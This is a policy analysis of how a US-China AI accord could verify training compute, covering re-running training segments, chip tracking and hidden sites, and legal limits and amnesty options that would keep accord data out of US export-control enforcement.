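1. During the run, the developer commits to each checkpoint, and to the code and data used in that hour, by publishing a hash. Network taps publish hashes of the traffic, which creates a separate record.
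2. After the run, the inspectors choose 24 segments at random.
3. The developer opens those records inside a closed cluster that both sides guard. The cluster starts from one checkpoint, repeats an hour of training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
4. The cluster compares the computing time that the declared work should have taken with the time that the power meters recorded.
5. It releases a single answer, yes or no.

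Each segment took 10,000 chip-hours, so a cluster of 500 H100s working just as efficiently would need 20 hours to repeat one and 20 days to repeat all 24. If 10 per cent of the segments were false, the inspectors would have about a 92 per cent chance of choosing at least one of them. If only 1 per cent were false, the chance would be about 21 per cent.

Re-running a segment shows that the declared code and data produce the declared result, but it does not prove that the developer obtained the result that way. A dishonest developer might construct a plausible record afterwards. Baker and colleagues propose further rules to make this harder. For example, the developer would have to start from random weights and put the training data in a random order, and inspectors could check both. Researchers have run only limited experiments on these defences.

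The inspectors must also rule out a second, undeclared run on the same chips. They can do this by calculating how much chip time the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of peak achieved)

An H100 can perform at most about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At 40 per cent of that rate, the declared run would take about 24 million chip-hours, which matches 10,000 chips running for 2,400 hours. If the meters showed 30 million chip-hours, the unexplained 6 million would be enough for another 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

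The answer depends on the 40 per cent utilisation figure. If a skilled team could have reached 50 per cent, the declared run needed only about 19 million chip-hours. An honest but less efficient developer would have to explain the other 5 million chip-hours, which a dishonest developer could have used for an undeclared run of almost 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That uncertainty would be tolerable if an accord limited runs to 10²⁵ operations, but too large if the limit were 10²⁴.

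### Where chip identity could escape

That calculation requires the chip's peak speed, and disclosing that speed would nearly identify the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the peak by comparing a chip with known models or scanning its internal structure, but either method would identify the chip.

Re-running has a similar problem. Computers round off numbers as they calculate, and different chips add numbers in different orders, so the same training can give slightly different weights. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that describes a complete checking system, an exact repeat requires knowing the chip model, the software versions and how the chips divided the work.

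The simplest way to repeat a training run exactly is to use the same chips. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the verifying side supplies and secures the closed cluster. To check a run done on Blackwells, the United States might therefore have to license Blackwells for export to China, and it would know which chips to send.

Software could instead imitate the original chip's arithmetic on a different chip. The draft's author has done this for a model with four billion parameters, but the method is not yet efficient. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed warned that fully emulating an AI chip takes about 10,000 times as much computing, which would limit inspectors to tiny samples. The draft also proposes having an untrusted machine repeat the training without access to the expected result, while a small trusted device compares that result with the machine's output. China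 could then supply the untrusted machine, in a closed cabinet, and nobody would need an export licence.

Inspectors who knew both a site's computing capacity and its power draw could work out which generation of chip it used. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used earlier, 10,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts. A Blackwell server uses about 40 per cent more power than an H100 server but works about two and a half times as fast, so the same capacity in Blackwells would draw about 8 megawatts. Huawei's Ascend 910Cs would need roughly 20 megawatts. An accord could prevent this inference by requiring sites to disclose either capacity or power but not both, or by having the two compared only inside the closed cluster.

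| Point in the check | What could escape | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the sealed records | Software written for one maker's chips | Open them only inside the closed cluster |
| Re-running a segment | The chip model | Imitate the chip in software, or let China supply the machine |
| Comparing power with work done | The chip's speed per watt | Compare inside the cluster and release no readings |
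| Installing taps and meters | The shape, cabling and cooling of the servers | Let Chinese staff install them behind covers, and inspect the connections |
| Checking a chip's signature | The maker, and the first buyer through the maker's records | Use anonymous signatures, or none |
| Releasing the result | Whatever the test program asked about the chips | Approve every program in advance and limit repeats |

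Even yes-or-no results can identify chips if there are enough of them. Three answers are enough to tell eight chip models apart, and 25 could single out one chip among the world's 20.2 million, which could lead BIS to a dealer. The same 25 answers would reveal almost nothing about an AI model's weights, which are billions of numbers. The working draft notes that a dishonest device could leak one such answer each time it deliberately failed, and proposes a limit on unexplained faults. A limit that protected weights well could be far too loose to protect serial numbers.

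The draft also proposes that the closed cluster run any program the inspectors send, so that they can re-examine old records as rules and methods change. Without limits, an inspector could send a program that checks whether the chips are Blackwells, so China would have to examine each program first. That would make the system slower to adapt.

### The dispute over backdoors in the H20

Building verification into the chips would remove some of the need for outside equipment, but China has already objected to the idea. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington promised to license H20 sales again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden means of access or control) in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's technology for locating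 chips and shutting them down remotely as mature.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. The regulator published no technical evidence, and Beijing had another reason to discourage purchases because it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the H20 was unsafe, but better evidence of how China would react to a proposal for American chips to send back information about their owners. American supporters of such features have openly recommended them for catching smugglers, and Nvidia has since begun requiring some foreign cloud companies to use its location software.

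Another objection is that, in most designs, the chip's maker holds the cryptographic keys, so it decides which software the chip will accept and certifies the chip's signatures. A company with smuggled H100s might have to contact Nvidia's servers to update the software or confirm a certificate, which could reveal the chips to Nvidia. American officials would have a corresponding problem with Ascend chips, because Huawei would hold the keys. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties might transfer the maker's authority to a verifier they choose.

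*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends abandoning the attempt to build complex chips that both governments trust. It says nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both rely on, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. It proposes instead attaching equipment from outside, so that each side needs to trust only its own processors. At least three small computers would sit inside the data centre, one trusted by China, one by the United States and one by a third party, and no result could leave until all of them agreed.

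The only components both sides would have to trust are simple optical parts, such as a splitter that sends the same light down two fibres. Engineers from both countries could take these apart. If an American tap sent out a hash, China would calculate the same hash from its own copy of the traffic and confirm that the tap had sent nothing else. Harack and colleagues outline a similar scheme that uses specialised verification hardware in ordinary data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

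Outside devices suit an export-control dispute better because they can work with any maker's chips without keys from Nvidia or Huawei. The draft's targets are a cost below 10 per cent of that of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1 per cent, and installation within weeks or months, but nobody has yet built the full system. China would also have to let American equipment into its most sensitive data centres, where the technicians connecting it would see the machines.

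### Controlling what inspectors see

Managed access, or inspection under agreed limits, could reduce what inspectors learn. Chemical and nuclear inspections offer precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. New START let the host cover a missile's warheads before the other side counted them.

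Chinese data centre staff could cover names and serial numbers before inspectors arrived, but a hardware engineer can often recognise a server from its size, connectors and cooling pipes. Hiding those would mean enclosing the whole rack, which would prevent inspectors from checking it for extra chips or undeclared cables.

Inspectors could use an instrument to check what is under a cover without seeing it themselves. American laboratories built two such devices for warheads, called CIVET and TRIS. CIVET analyses a warhead's radiation on simple hardware with jointly developed software, and shows inspectors only whether the object passes. TRIS works similarly but uses custom electronics. An equivalent for AI could run a standard calculation on a covered rack and show only whether its capacity was within the declared figure. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI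 Treaties*, the preparations an AI treaty would need include developing secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing its secrets. Until someone builds such an instrument, covers would protect China but weaken inspections.

Beijing might accept inspectors from third countries more readily than American ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire them to conduct interviews, which would be quicker than creating an international agency. The choice of country would matter for export controls, because a Malaysian or Singaporean inspector might recognise equipment that had passed through a company in their own country. American intelligence could also target any inspector. Chinese escorts could watch what inspectors did, as escorts do in nuclear inspections, but could not control what the inspectors said later.

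Keeping records inside the data centre would limit what inspectors could take away. The working draft would let only hashes and agreed results leave, so even encrypted copies of the data would stay on site. Every site would then need its own closed cluster, and each cluster would have to be guarded. A few shared clusters would be easier to protect, but the data would have to travel to them. Amodo, which develops tools of this kind, is asking governments and companies which claims they most want to check. Inspectors would need to see less equipment if an accord required them to check fewer claims.

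### Hidden sites and the need for supply records

These methods apply only to machines that inspectors know about. To rule out hidden ones, governments would probably start with satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. At 10 megawatts, cooling towers or large chillers stand out on a fairly small building. A 1-megawatt site can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and hotels, and a 100-kilowatt site fits in a shipping container.

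The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which software examining satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better with smaller sites, or worse with sites a government has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

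They equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100e. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, 10 megawatts would power about 7,000 H100s. The same power would run enough Blackwells to provide almost 13,000 H100e. So the smuggled chips that China would most want to conceal also fit the most computing into a small site.

Whether a site of that size matters depends on the accord's limit. The table shows how long hidden H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would take to reach each of three limits.

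| Limit on a training run | 1,000 hidden H100s | 10,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 80 years | 8 years |

Published proposals span this range. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor computing capacity above that of about 16 H100s, while two other proposals would ban only runs above 10²⁷. Satellites could do much of the monitoring for the 10²⁷ limit, unless a developer combined many hidden sites. But a developer could break the 10²⁴ limit in a month with a site far too small for satellites to detect reliably.

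*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore favours tracking chips over searching for secret buildings. Developers may learn to spread training over many small sites, but only a few companies make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began.

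A safety accord and export enforcement overlap most in that first search. Inspectors would compare the chips makers had sold with the chips owners had declared, then look for any that were undeclared. Public data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest and leave about a million unexplained. If a shipment of Blackwells was no longer with its first buyer, accord inspectors and BIS would both need to find out where it was, and both would be led to the same dealer.

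A closed cluster could keep some of this secret. China could enter its sealed list of serial numbers, makers their sales, and other countries their stocks. The cluster could then report only how many chips appeared in the sales records but on no country's list. That number would never be zero, because owners scrap some chips and leave others in boxes. Once the inspectors decided it was too large to ignore, they would have to ask about particular shipments.

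Chip tracking is attractive mainly because TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips. But inspectors would also have to count chips at SMIC's factories in China, which would reveal the yields that China keeps secret. Under the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production.

The parties could protect existing dealers by tracking only chips made after the accord began. Most chips smuggled earlier would then stay outside the records unless their owners declared them. A secret project that gathered 66,000 H100e, a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled stock, would need about 15 months to reach 10²⁷ operations but only 11 hours to reach 10²⁴. A strict limit on training would therefore be hard to verify without the old supply records.

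## Could legal limits or an amnesty keep accord data out of enforcement?

An accord could let inspectors see old supply records but limit what governments did with them. The usual tool is a use restriction, a legal rule that lets a government use information only for the purpose for which it received it. Under such a rule, American officials could use a Chinese inventory to check whether China was keeping to a limit on AI training, but not to bring charges against a chip dealer or refuse an export licence.

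A narrow restriction would cover only the inventory itself. BIS could not cite a declared serial number in a case, but it could ask the server's maker who bought the server, obtain that buyer's invoices and build the case on those. To protect the dealer, the restriction would also have to cover any evidence officials found because of the inventory.

American criminal law has a broad rule of this kind for witnesses who testify under immunity. Prosecutors may not use the testimony or anything derived from it, and must prove that their evidence came from elsewhere. In 1990 an appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a former White House aide, because trial witnesses might have drawn on what he had told Congress under immunity. But immunity protects only the witness, and prosecutors often grant it to get evidence against other people, who here would include chip dealers. To keep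 its data from being used against a dealer, an accord would have to protect someone who had declared nothing.

### Who would hold the records?

In the simplest arrangement, the two governments would exchange declarations, giving the United States a copy of China's inventory. A joint commission could instead keep both inventories in a guarded room and release nothing without both sides' consent, but its American members could still report what they had read.

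An international body with its own staff could hold the records and tell governments only whether each party was complying. A 1945 US law lets the president make such a body's archives immune from search, so a congressional committee could not easily obtain them. Any copy that American officials brought home would lose that protection.

Published proposals do not settle whether accord data can be kept out of enforcement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), puts the United States and China on a governing Executive Council and supports each country's own efforts to verify compliance. Checks that each government makes itself are more convincing, but both governments would need much of the raw data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) assigns monitoring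 to an International AI Agency and leaves chip access to a separate Secure Chips Agreement, which would deny the best chips to countries that stayed out. That separation would protect dealers only if the agency did not pass on what it learned about them.

### Could Washington keep its promise?

A president could promise in an executive agreement not to use the data for enforcement, but the next president could withdraw from the agreement. A treaty would be firmer because it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate and becomes federal law. Congress could still override the treaty within the United States by passing a later statute.

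Congress has removed this kind of protection before. Federal law made census answers confidential, but Congress suspended the rule in March 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Census Bureau later gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. A crisis over Taiwan could create similar pressure to break a promise to China that accord data would stay out of enforcement.

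Congressional committees could also demand the data. An administration might resist a subpoena, but it could do little about a member who had seen the records and chose to reveal them. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Constitution protected him from prosecution for doing so.

A ban on using accord data would be harder to police for entity listings than for prosecutions. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which organisations to list. Some of those departments would probably help to carry out an accord, so the same official might handle Chinese declarations and vote on listings. The committee can rely on classified information, and US law exempts most of its decisions from ordinary judicial review. If BIS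 listed a dealer in Singapore, China could not tell whether the lead had come from the inventory it declared or from customs data.

Separate staff would help keep accord data out of enforcement, as would a rule requiring BIS to show an independent source for any action against a supplier in the inventory. But an analyst who has learned from the data which warehouse matters can usually find another reason to look there. China could leave the accord after a breach, but the United States would still have the information.

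### What US law does with chemical declarations

Congress faced a similar problem with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty, in force since 1997, requires governments to declare certain chemical plants, many of them private, and to admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Congress set the U.S. rules for data from these declarations and inspections in a 1998 law, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code.

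The law protects companies' secrets from the public. Officials may not release confidential business information in response to a freedom-of-information request, and anyone who wilfully leaks it faces up to five years in prison. The government can still publish information if it decides that this is in the national interest. It must normally give the company 30 days' notice, and a hearing if the company objects, but it can skip the notice for national security or law enforcement reasons.

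The law gives companies no such protection from other enforcers. Under it, agencies "shall" share the information "for enforcement of this chapter or any other law", so an agency holding evidence of an export offence would have a duty to share it with export enforcers. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can also obtain the data by written request, without a subpoena.

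BIS collects the chemical declarations itself, under rules set out in its *Confidential Business Information*. Those rules repeat the duty to share information for the enforcement of any other law. If Congress copied this model for AI, American data centres would send their declarations to BIS, which enforces the chip controls and so would not have to ask another agency for them.

Those rules mostly concern what American companies tell their own government. The United States receives foreign declarations through the OPCW, which lets each country mark its information "restricted", "protected" or "highly protected". Governments that receive it must limit access accordingly, and inspectors must keep what they learn secret for five years after leaving the job. Article VII of the Convention also restricts how governments use such information, including what China declares, to purposes connected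 with their rights and obligations under the treaty.

The American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention does not clearly carry out the treaty's limits on using declarations. The law's duty to share covers "information" without limiting the word to information from American companies, so officials could read it to include foreign declarations. Courts try to reconcile a statute with a treaty, but if they cannot, they follow the later one. Here that would be the law, which Congress passed in 1998, a year after the Senate approved the Convention. For an AI accord, Congress would have to explicitly ban the use of Chinese declarations in export enforcement, because copying the chemical weapons law could instead require officials to share them.

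### Suppliers' names in Iraq

UN inspectors in Iraq kept suppliers' names from the public but did not promise to leave the suppliers alone. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to dismantle Iraq's banned weapons. Its chairman, Rolf Ekeus, planned to give the Council a classified list of the companies and governments that had helped Iraq. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq’s Nuclear Suppliers May Never Be Named*, a government could ask for details about itself and its own companies but could not see the whole list.

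Ekeus told The Independent in *Iraq gives UN list of foreign arms suppliers* that he wanted the suppliers' names to stop future supplies. He would not recommend lifting the oil embargo until Iraq had given a full account of its suppliers. Iraq's earlier tactic had been to find out which suppliers the UN already knew about and admit only to those. China could do the same by declaring only the chips that American prosecutors have already described.

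Secrecy helped the inspectors get information from the companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful* describes how inspectors asked suppliers what they had sold and checked the answers against other evidence, which often exposed middlemen and front companies. Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, said in 2002 that no foreign supplier would talk to inspectors again if the inspectors published the names. In The Irish Times' *Dossier on Iraqi arms names Western suppliers*, David Albright, a former inspector, gave another reason for the secrecy, saying that France, Germany, Britain and other European countries had wanted to avoid embarrassment.

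UNMOVIC left suppliers' names out of its history of the inspections, but the inspectors could not control every copy of the records that named them. In December 2002 Iraq gave the UN a declaration of about 12,000 pages. The Security Council had agreed that UN specialists would examine it first, but the United States obtained a full copy early. Blix planned to remove the suppliers' names from the version for the ten Council members without nuclear weapons. Within two weeks a German newspaper had published the names of 24 American companies from the secret parts, according to Democracy Now!'s *Top Secret Iraq Weapons Report Says* (2002). Some of UNSCOM's confidential working notes, including records of conversations with suppliers, also reached an American research group, which told RFE/RL that it had obtained them by "private means".

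UNSCOM also depended on governments for its experts. One participant recalled in a United Nations interview that the UN paid only for support staff, while governments provided the professional staff and much of the equipment. In early 1999, American newspapers, citing US officials, reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports confirmed part of that accusation and made UNSCOM harder to defend. They did not cause the breakdown in inspections, because the inspectors had already left Iraq just before American and British air strikes in December 1998. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees, and Iraq admitted no weapons inspectors under the Council's disarmament mandate until November 2002. China took part in those debates as a permanent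 member of the Council, so its officials would have good reason to ask who would employ the inspectors in an AI accord.

### The audit agreement of 2022

The closest precedent between the United States and China involves the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Chinese authorities obstructed its work in mainland China and Hong Kong for more than a decade.

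U.S. and Chinese regulators tried to solve this in a 2013 memorandum that limited how they could use each other's documents. Subject to Inquiry's *The PCAOB and Chinese Regulators Reach Enforcement Cooperation Agreement* (2013) explains that each side had to state why it wanted a document and needed written consent before passing it to another regulator. But there were large exceptions. The PCAOB only had to notify China before giving material to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and either side could release information in response to a "legally enforceable demand" or use it for any other purpose its own laws permitted.

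China could refuse requests that broke its laws or harmed its essential national interests, and the PCAOB received little. In a note added to its original announcement, the PCAOB (2013) says Chinese cooperation was insufficient for its enforcement work. A trial inspection in 2016 also failed. Lee (2022), in *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities*, recounts that Chinese officials withheld or blacked out documents that they said might contain state secrets.

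Congress then passed a law in 2020 that would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect its auditor for three years running. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk. In August 2022 China signed a new agreement. According to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022), inspectors could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese officials, see complete papers, keep what they needed and interview the staff. Lee adds that they could view some "restricted data" only in a closed setting, but could keep it if necessary and pass it to the SEC. The SEC could use it for all its purposes, including enforcement.

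American regulators therefore used their leverage to get more access and fewer limits on use. The published commitments do not mention BIS, and export enforcement is not one of the SEC's purposes. But the law that created the PCAOB lets it share material with the Attorney General in some cases, so a Chinese company could not be certain that its files would stay with financial regulators.

The two governments described the agreement differently. Chinese officials said they would obtain and transfer the papers themselves and take part in the interviews. The agreement still worked, at least at first. In a statement carried by the legal publisher CCH, SEC chair Gary Gensler said that China had complied in 2022 and that inspectors had seen unredacted papers.

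Chip disclosures are unlikely to produce the same result. Two weeks before the agreement, five of China's largest state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Lee reads this as a likely sign that Beijing put security above the benefits of an American listing. An AI accord could not allow a similar exit, because it would have to cover the most sensitive data centres. A full chip inventory would also contain state secrets, whereas a Chinese official said in 2022 that audit papers generally do not.

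### Chinese laws that would need exceptions

Chinese companies could break Chinese law by answering an inspector's questions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* traces the audit dispute partly to 2009 rules that limited foreign access to audit documents on national security grounds. China's Securities Law, as amended in 2019, bars foreign regulators from investigating directly in China and bars anyone from sending them securities documents without official consent.

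The Data Security Law of 2021 would matter more for chips. It lets companies export "important data" under security rules, although Lee describes it as an express ban on giving such data to foreign organisations. It does forbid companies to give any data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without approval. That ban would probably cover a declaration sent to BIS, because BIS has its own criminal investigators. The State Secrets Law could also apply to military or government data centres, and a technician who described one to an inspector might face prosecution.

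These laws would not prevent an accord, because Beijing can approve disclosures under them, but they would let Chinese officials block inspectors one document at a time, as in 2016. To avoid this, an accord could require China to approve whole categories of information in advance and to protect the staff who provide it.

### An amnesty for declared chips

The United States could also make the information less dangerous to disclose by offering an amnesty. It would treat China's declared chips as lawful and would not pursue the people who had bought them. There appears to be no published design for such an amnesty.

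Keeping accord data out of enforcement would take several legal steps. BIS would have to authorise the use, repair and resale of the declared chips, which General Prohibition Ten could otherwise forbid. BIS can already give such permission in individual cases. The Justice Department would also have to promise not to prosecute past buyers. A presidential pardon would be a stronger guarantee, because a later president cannot revoke it. A pardon can cover a whole class of people without naming them, as President Carter's 1977 pardon of Vietnam draft evaders did. But a pardon would not stop BIS from refusing a buyer's next licence, so a promise not to refuse it would still depend on the administration in office.

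The best argument for an amnesty is that it would remove the main reason to hide smuggled chips. If undeclared Blackwells turned up later, China could no longer plausibly blame smuggling, and inspectors would have better grounds to suspect a forbidden AI project. An amnesty would also block fewer prosecutions as time passes, since prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges for a federal crime.

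The main objection is that an amnesty would reward smuggling. Chinese companies that obeyed the rules and used weaker chips would gain nothing, while competitors that smuggled in Blackwells could keep them and perhaps have Nvidia repair them. Buyers might also expect a second amnesty after the first.

Announcing an amnesty's cut-off date in advance could make the problem worse. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that smugglers brought roughly 500,000 H100e into China in 2025. If negotiators announced the date six months ahead and smuggling continued at that pace, another 250,000 H100e would qualify, more than a third of the estimated stock at the end of 2025. Any rush to buy before the cut-off would add to that total.

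A cut-off date in the past would remove the reason to rush chips into China, but inspectors would have to check when each chip arrived. The maker's records show when it sold a chip, but inspectors would need the chip's serial number to search them, and that number would also identify the first buyer. Cryptography could partly solve this. Nvidia could commit cryptographically to a list of the chips it sold before the cut-off, and China could prove that each declared chip was on the list without revealing which one. The proof would not exclude a chip that Nvidia sold to a Malaysian buyer before the cut-off but that a smuggler moved to China afterwards.

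Negotiators could also limit whom the amnesty protected.

| Amnesty for chips that arrived by a fixed date | Who would be safe | Who could still face US action | Likely effect on declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Owners and dealers | People who smuggle later | Gives the most reason to be honest, and would be the hardest to get through Congress |
| Chips only | Nobody, though owners could lawfully run and repair the chips | Owners and dealers | Many owners would still hide chips for fear of an Entity listing |
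| Intermediaries excluded | Chinese owners | Dealers and shell companies, mostly abroad | Owners could declare, but China might lose suppliers |

The United States used something like the last version against tax evasion. Between 2009 and 2018, about 56,000 taxpayers with undeclared foreign accounts came forward in return for reduced penalties and protection from prosecution. They paid $11.1 billion and had to identify the banks and advisers that had helped them, which gave investigators evidence against those intermediaries.

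Congress would probably find an amnesty that covers owners but not dealers easiest to accept. How much that would hurt China depends on what it declares. Excluding dealers would do them little harm if China declared only totals, but an amnesty for owners alone might not be enough if it declared serial numbers.

An American amnesty would not bind other countries. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over server sales, and it could keep bringing such cases whatever the United States promised. China would also need to offer an amnesty, since companies that evaded Chinese customs or import limits would otherwise have a reason to hide chips from their own government.

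### Licences in return for transparency

China would have less need to protect dealers if it could buy the chips lawfully. Baker and colleagues point out that American controls on whole countries affect harmless uses as well as the military uses that motivate them. They argue that if inspectors could verify how buyers used exported chips, American companies could sell more of them while the government met the same security aims. For China, this could mean licences for data centres that accepted monitoring.

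The January 2026 policy on H200 licences already contains a weak version of the idea. It requires Chinese buyers to show that they have "sufficient security procedures" and will not use the chips for military purposes, according to a Reuters report quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*.

Such an offer would give Washington less leverage than it had over audits. Chinese companies valued the American listings they stood to lose, but Beijing has been limiting H200 imports, so threatening to withhold those chips would put much less pressure on it. Beijing would probably value Blackwells more, but Congress is moving to ban their sale to China.

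Some American officials reject the idea of a trade. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China in *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation". The Trump administration has already used the controls in trade talks, so his position is more a recommendation to Washington than a prediction of what China can expect.

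Others want to use the controls to get a safety agreement. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept limits on the pace of AI that would leave it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. For chips, that would mean threatening tighter controls and offering not to impose them if China agreed. The threat could persuade China to negotiate, but tighter controls would also give China more to lose from an honest inventory. Washington would therefore have to settle the terms of relief before it asked for the inventory.

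Chatham House doubts that the controls give Washington that much leverage. It accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but argues that developers can compensate with better algorithms and model designs. It would add other controls, such as compute thresholds and checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud. If it is right, an offer to relax chip controls will lose value over time, which is a reason to make the trade early. Chatham House also calls recent US policy "inconsistent and mercurial". Washington could stop issuing licences a year after a Chinese company exposed its suppliers to get them.

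The Institute for Progress recommended in August 2026 that the United States tighten its controls to gain time and leverage while using its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It also wants BIS to track chip sales and intelligence agencies to develop their own ways to monitor compute. Each proposal makes sense for Washington, but a Chinese negotiator would see the same government building verification tools and strengthening enforcement.

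Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a US choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, but says a middle path is more likely. A middle path could be the worst setting for this kind of exchange, because some enforcement would keep dealers at risk while partial relief would give China less in return for exposing them.

Releasing chips in instalments would reduce how much each side had to trust the other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact should make cheating easy enough to detect, and harmful enough to the cheater, that compliance is the rational choice. Suppose Washington licensed 200,000 H200s a year in four equal shipments and released each shipment after a successful inspection. If inspectors found a hidden site after the second shipment, China would keep 100,000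 chips and lose the next 100,000. The loss would deter China only if it wanted the chips, and its own limits on H200 imports suggest that it might not.
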